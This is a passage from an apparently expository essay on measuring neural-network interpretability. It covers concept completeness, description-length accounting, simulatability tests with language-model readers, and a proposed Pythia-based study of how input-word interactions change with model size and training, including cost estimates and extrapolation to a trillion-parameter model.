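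3. Train a small network, $g$, to rebuild the layer's activity from these concept scores alone.
4. Feed the rebuilt activity through the rest of the original network and check the answers.

The score is

$$\eta=\frac{a_{\text{concepts}}-a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{random}}},$$

where $a_{\text{concepts}}$ is the accuracy with the best possible $g$, $a_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal accuracy and $a_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and the concepts allow 86%, completeness is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9.

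A set of concepts can be sufficient to explain a network's output even when each concept explains nothing on its own. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each concept is present half the time, and the network's answer depends on whether an odd number of them are present. If there are ten concepts, any nine have a completeness of 0, because the missing one could always reverse the answer, while all ten have a completeness of 1. A researcher who added concepts one at a time would see no improvement in completeness until adding the tenth.

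The calculation is much simpler with a single concept and a yes-or-no answer. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the main term is then the accuracy of guessing the model's more common answer among inputs with the concept for those inputs, and its more common answer among inputs without the concept for the rest. Suppose half the texts contain a concept, and the model answers "yes" to 90% of those and "no" to 70% of the others. The main term is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8. This version doesn't require training $g$, which can take a long time.

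Researchers would have to change completeness slightly to use it on a language model. Yeh's group compared the answers obtained from the concepts with the correct labels, so a set of concepts could score well even if it got different inputs right than the network did. Comparing the answers with the model's own choice of next token would avoid this. The score also depends on the choice of $g$. Yeh's group used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, and a more powerful one might itself perform some of the computation that the explanation attributes to the concepts.

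A long enough list of directions can also easily reach a high score, whether or not the directions mean anything. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if people can't make sense of a complete set, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

### Description length

Completeness needs a counterweight that penalises long lists. Description length, an idea from information theory, is the number of bits required to write down an explanation together with everything it gets wrong:

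$$L=L_{\text{inventory}}+\sum_x\left(L_{\text{active}}(x)+L_{\text{errors}}(x)\right).$$

The first term is the space needed to store the list of concepts once. For each input $x$, the other terms are the space needed to specify the active concepts and their strengths, and the space needed to correct the remaining errors.

The formula separates the size of the inventory from the number of features used in each prediction. Suppose 50 features are active at a time. Identifying them takes about 450 bits if the inventory has 10,000 features and about 780 bits if it has a million. Making the inventory a hundred times as large therefore less than doubles the length of each prediction's description. But if each feature is a direction specified by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the inventory itself grows from 82 megabytes to 8.2 gigabytes.

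Description length can also replace the 5% threshold. Researchers would keep adding interactions until the next one no longer shortened the total description, which covers both the interactions and the remaining errors. For a twelve-word prompt, recording one more interaction takes 12 bits to identify its words, 1 bit for AND or OR and perhaps 16 bits for its effect. If the errors look like random noise, describing them takes 29 fewer bits, enough to offset this addition, when the interaction lowers the mean squared error over the 4,096 masked versions by about 1%.

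The two ways of counting might agree. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that most interactions below their threshold have an effect of exactly zero, because a sum of so many scores would rarely be tiny by chance. If they are right, halving the threshold should barely change the count, which is easy to check.

### Whether a reader can predict the model

An explanation could do well on all of these measures and still not help a reader. Simulatability is how accurately someone who has the explanation can predict the model's answers to new inputs. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) measured it using a language model, usually GPT-4o mini, as the reader, because experiments with people would have cost too much. They ran more than 23,000 tests for about seven dollars.

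The models to predict were classifiers that sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. A full test had three phases:

1. The reader received a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that mattered most for each class.
2. It saw 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer.
3. It predicted the classifier's answers to 20 new texts, without any explanations.

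The classifier had got half of the 40 texts wrong, so a reader who simply gave the correct answers would do badly.

The concepts clearly helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". When the reader saw the real names, it seems to have solved the task itself and ignored the concepts. With hidden names and no example answers, concepts from the three best extraction methods raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. When the reader also saw the 20 examples, they raised it by about 6 points, and explaining each example separately added nothing.

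How the researchers extracted the concepts also made a difference. The table compares each kind of concept with no explanation, counting a tie as half a win.

| Source of the concepts | Wins | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 65% | 7.6 points |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57% | 3.9 points |
| Independent component analysis | 57% | 3.5 points |
| Single neurons | 53% | 2.1 points |
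| Principal component analysis | 47% | −1.8 points |
| Singular value decomposition | 44% | −2.8 points |

Non-negative matrix factorization describes activity as a sum of parts that never cancel each other. It requires activity without negative numbers, so the researchers could use it only on specially modified classifiers. In direct comparisons it beat single neurons by 1 point. The two lowest-ranked methods compress the activity into as few dimensions as possible, and the reader did slightly worse with their concepts than with no explanation.

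Poché's group also checked which other measures correlated with simulatability. The number of concepts in the inventory had almost no relation to it (rank correlation −0.08), but simulatability tended to be lower when a larger share of concepts was active at once (−0.62). This fits the second view, since a long inventory needn't make an explanation hard to use if few entries matter at a time. The result is not very surprising, though, because the prompts listed only the important concepts. Completeness had a correlation of only 0.28 with simulatability, so it is a poor substitute for testing readers.

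These gains are modest, and Poché and colleagues conclude that their readers didn't really grasp the classifiers. It also hasn't been shown that people would rank the methods in the same order. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score can reflect the simulating model's skill rather than a good description. They also report that in a related test, where a language model predicts a neuron's activity from a written description, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

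Readers are especially likely to succeed through their own skill when the task is to predict the next token, because anyone who knows English will guess "line" after "straight". A fair test would include prompts where the model does something unexpected, such as OPT-1.3B's mistake about Newton's birthplace. It would also give some readers the concepts from a different prompt. If those readers predicted equally well, the correct concepts would not have helped the others.

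### A study that separates parameters from data

With these measures, researchers could return to the 2023 question of what happens as models grow. They would need models that let them vary parameters and training data separately. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides a suite of models for such comparisons, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and each has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is a close counterpart of OPT-1.3B, which Shen's group tested.

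Comparing the eight finished models varies the number of parameters while keeping the text fixed. Comparing one model's checkpoints varies both the amount of text and the number of training steps. Biderman's group partly address this with a second copy of the suite, trained on the same text without near-duplicates. The deduplicated text has only 207 billion tokens, so the models were trained on about half of it twice. Comparing checkpoints from just before and after the repetition begins would show the effect of more training without new text.

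A cleaner method is to train small models from scratch on different amounts of text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) did this with 20, 60 and 300 billion tokens to study the order in which models read their data. It lists training times of about 530, 1,140 and 2,730 hours on an A100, a graphics processor common in research, for models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

The Pythia models differ in more than size. The smallest had a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) about eight times that of the largest, and the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter one. Either difference could cause a bump in the curve at one size. Researchers could estimate the ordinary variation between training runs by comparing runs from different random starting points. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models handle ambiguous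 words, describes nine such runs for Pythia models.

Before running any model, the researchers should fix:

- the prompts and the twelve words to mask in each
- the next word to explain, which should be the same for every model
- the stand-in for masked words
- the threshold, the noise allowance and the largest acceptable error

The prompts should cover arithmetic, dates and long-range references as well as stock phrases, and researchers should choose them regardless of how well the models do on them. Since the training text is public, researchers could leave out prompts that appear in it. They could also count how often each phrase occurs there, to test whether the interactions reflect more than word statistics.

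Numerical precision also needs more attention than usual, because AND interactions amplify small rounding errors in the scores. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran all its Pythia models with 32-bit numbers because of a known problem with the 16-bit numbers used in training.

### What the study would cost

The table assumes 4,096 masked runs for each twelve-word prompt.

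| Measurement | Masked runs |
|---|---|
| 200 prompts of 12 words, one model | 819,200 |
| The same prompts, eight sizes | 6.6 million |
| The same prompts, eight sizes, 20 checkpoints each | 131 million |
| 200 texts of 100 parts, one model, with SPEX | 4 million |
| 200 texts of 100 parts, one model, with ProxySPEX | about 400,000 |

The figures for longer texts use the estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts.

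Each run is short. With 40-token prompts, measuring the eight finished models would take very roughly 45 hours on one A100 at half its top speed for 32-bit numbers. Measuring twenty checkpoints of each would take about 900 hours, which is less computing time than training the 160-million-parameter model once.

Two hundred prompts should be enough to detect a fairly small trend. If the number of interactions has a standard deviation of 40 across prompts, each model's average has a standard error of about 3. Using the same prompts for every model further reduces the uncertainty in the differences between models.

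### Rising, flat and falling counts

If larger models trained on the same text use more combinations per prediction, that would support the guess that extra capacity goes into more complicated patterns, especially if the average order rises too. If the count falls as one model is trained on more text, that would support the other guess, that better training leaves cleaner features. Both effects could appear in the same study. A commercial model has more parameters and more training text, so its count would depend on which effect is stronger.

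If the count stayed the same as models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, that would be good evidence for the Shanghai group's argument that sparsity depends on the task rather than the network's size. But if the count stayed at 2,000 out of 4,096, that would still refute the claim that the concepts are few.

A concept count that falls as models get larger is the hardest result to interpret. Larger models learn more from the same text, so a 12-billion-parameter model may resemble a smaller one that has trained for longer. Comparing checkpoints with equal prediction error would help separate the effect of size from the effect of longer training. A model's list of concepts can also be short because it ignores most of the prompt, just as the image classifiers ignored most of the image when colour was enough to find the answer. The fall would be evidence of simpler reasoning only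 if the larger models also answered at least as well as the smaller ones.

None of this would measure the inventory, which requires dictionaries for every model size. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) presents dictionaries that cover 32 checkpoints for each of four open models, OLMo-2-7B and three sizes of Pythia. These dictionaries describe only the weights that turn a model's final activity into word scores, so they leave out the middle layers, which most work on features has studied.

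### Who has come closest

No published study appears to count interactions in this controlled way. The models that Lou and colleagues compared differed in more than size, and Qin and colleagues measured the stability of interactions, not their number.

The missing study could be done with existing tools, since other researchers have used nearly the same design for different questions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses six Pythia sizes, with 154 checkpoints and repeated runs, to find out which training examples matter at each stage. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) applies an alternating sum like the Harsanyi formula to eight checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but it measures interactions between neighbouring layers rather than input words. Wang and colleagues, whose study of concept learning used two Pythia sizes, call for replication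 across scale, architecture and data order.

### Extending the result to larger models

Even a clean trend across the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, would stop far short of K3, which has 2.8 trillion. K3 is about 230 times as large as the largest Pythia model, which is about 170 times as large as the smallest, so extending the curve to K3 would more than double its range on a logarithmic scale. Three things together would justify this extrapolation.

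The trend has to be stable across model sizes, including the largest. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on some tasks began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had appeared in training. The change came after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through, and was largely absent from smaller models, so a researcher who tested only the five smaller sizes would have had no reason to expect it.

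A mechanism should also predict the trend, and the sparsity theorem is a candidate. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024), which also reports sparse interactions in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, puts the number of salient interactions at roughly $n^\kappa/\tau$ for $n$ words and a threshold of $\tau$, with $\kappa$ between 0.9 and 1.2. The count should therefore stay flat with model size unless $\kappa$ or the formula's constant factor changes. Going from 6 to 12 words should roughly double the count, whereas the number of possible pairs more than quadruples. If both predictions held across all Pythia sizes, there would be more reason to trust the trend than a line fitting the points.

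Finally, someone has to publish a forecast, with a margin of error, of the count for a model that nobody has measured, and the forecast has to be right. Researchers could start by fitting the trend to seven Pythia sizes and predicting the eighth. Suppose the count turns out to be proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.05, give or take 0.03. If the count is 100 interactions for the 12-billion-parameter model, it should be between about 110 and 155 for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a count of 400 would refute the trend.

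Open-weight models with a trillion or more parameters now make such a test possible, at least for a well-funded group. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters on each token, so running 200 prompts through it would take only about nine times as much arithmetic as running them through the largest Pythia model. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because even at one byte per parameter, K3 would fill 35 processors that have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

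K3 can't replace the controlled study, because a forecast could fail on K3 due to the model's mixture-of-experts design or undisclosed training data rather than its size. A forecast that succeeded despite those differences would be much stronger evidence than another good fit on small models.
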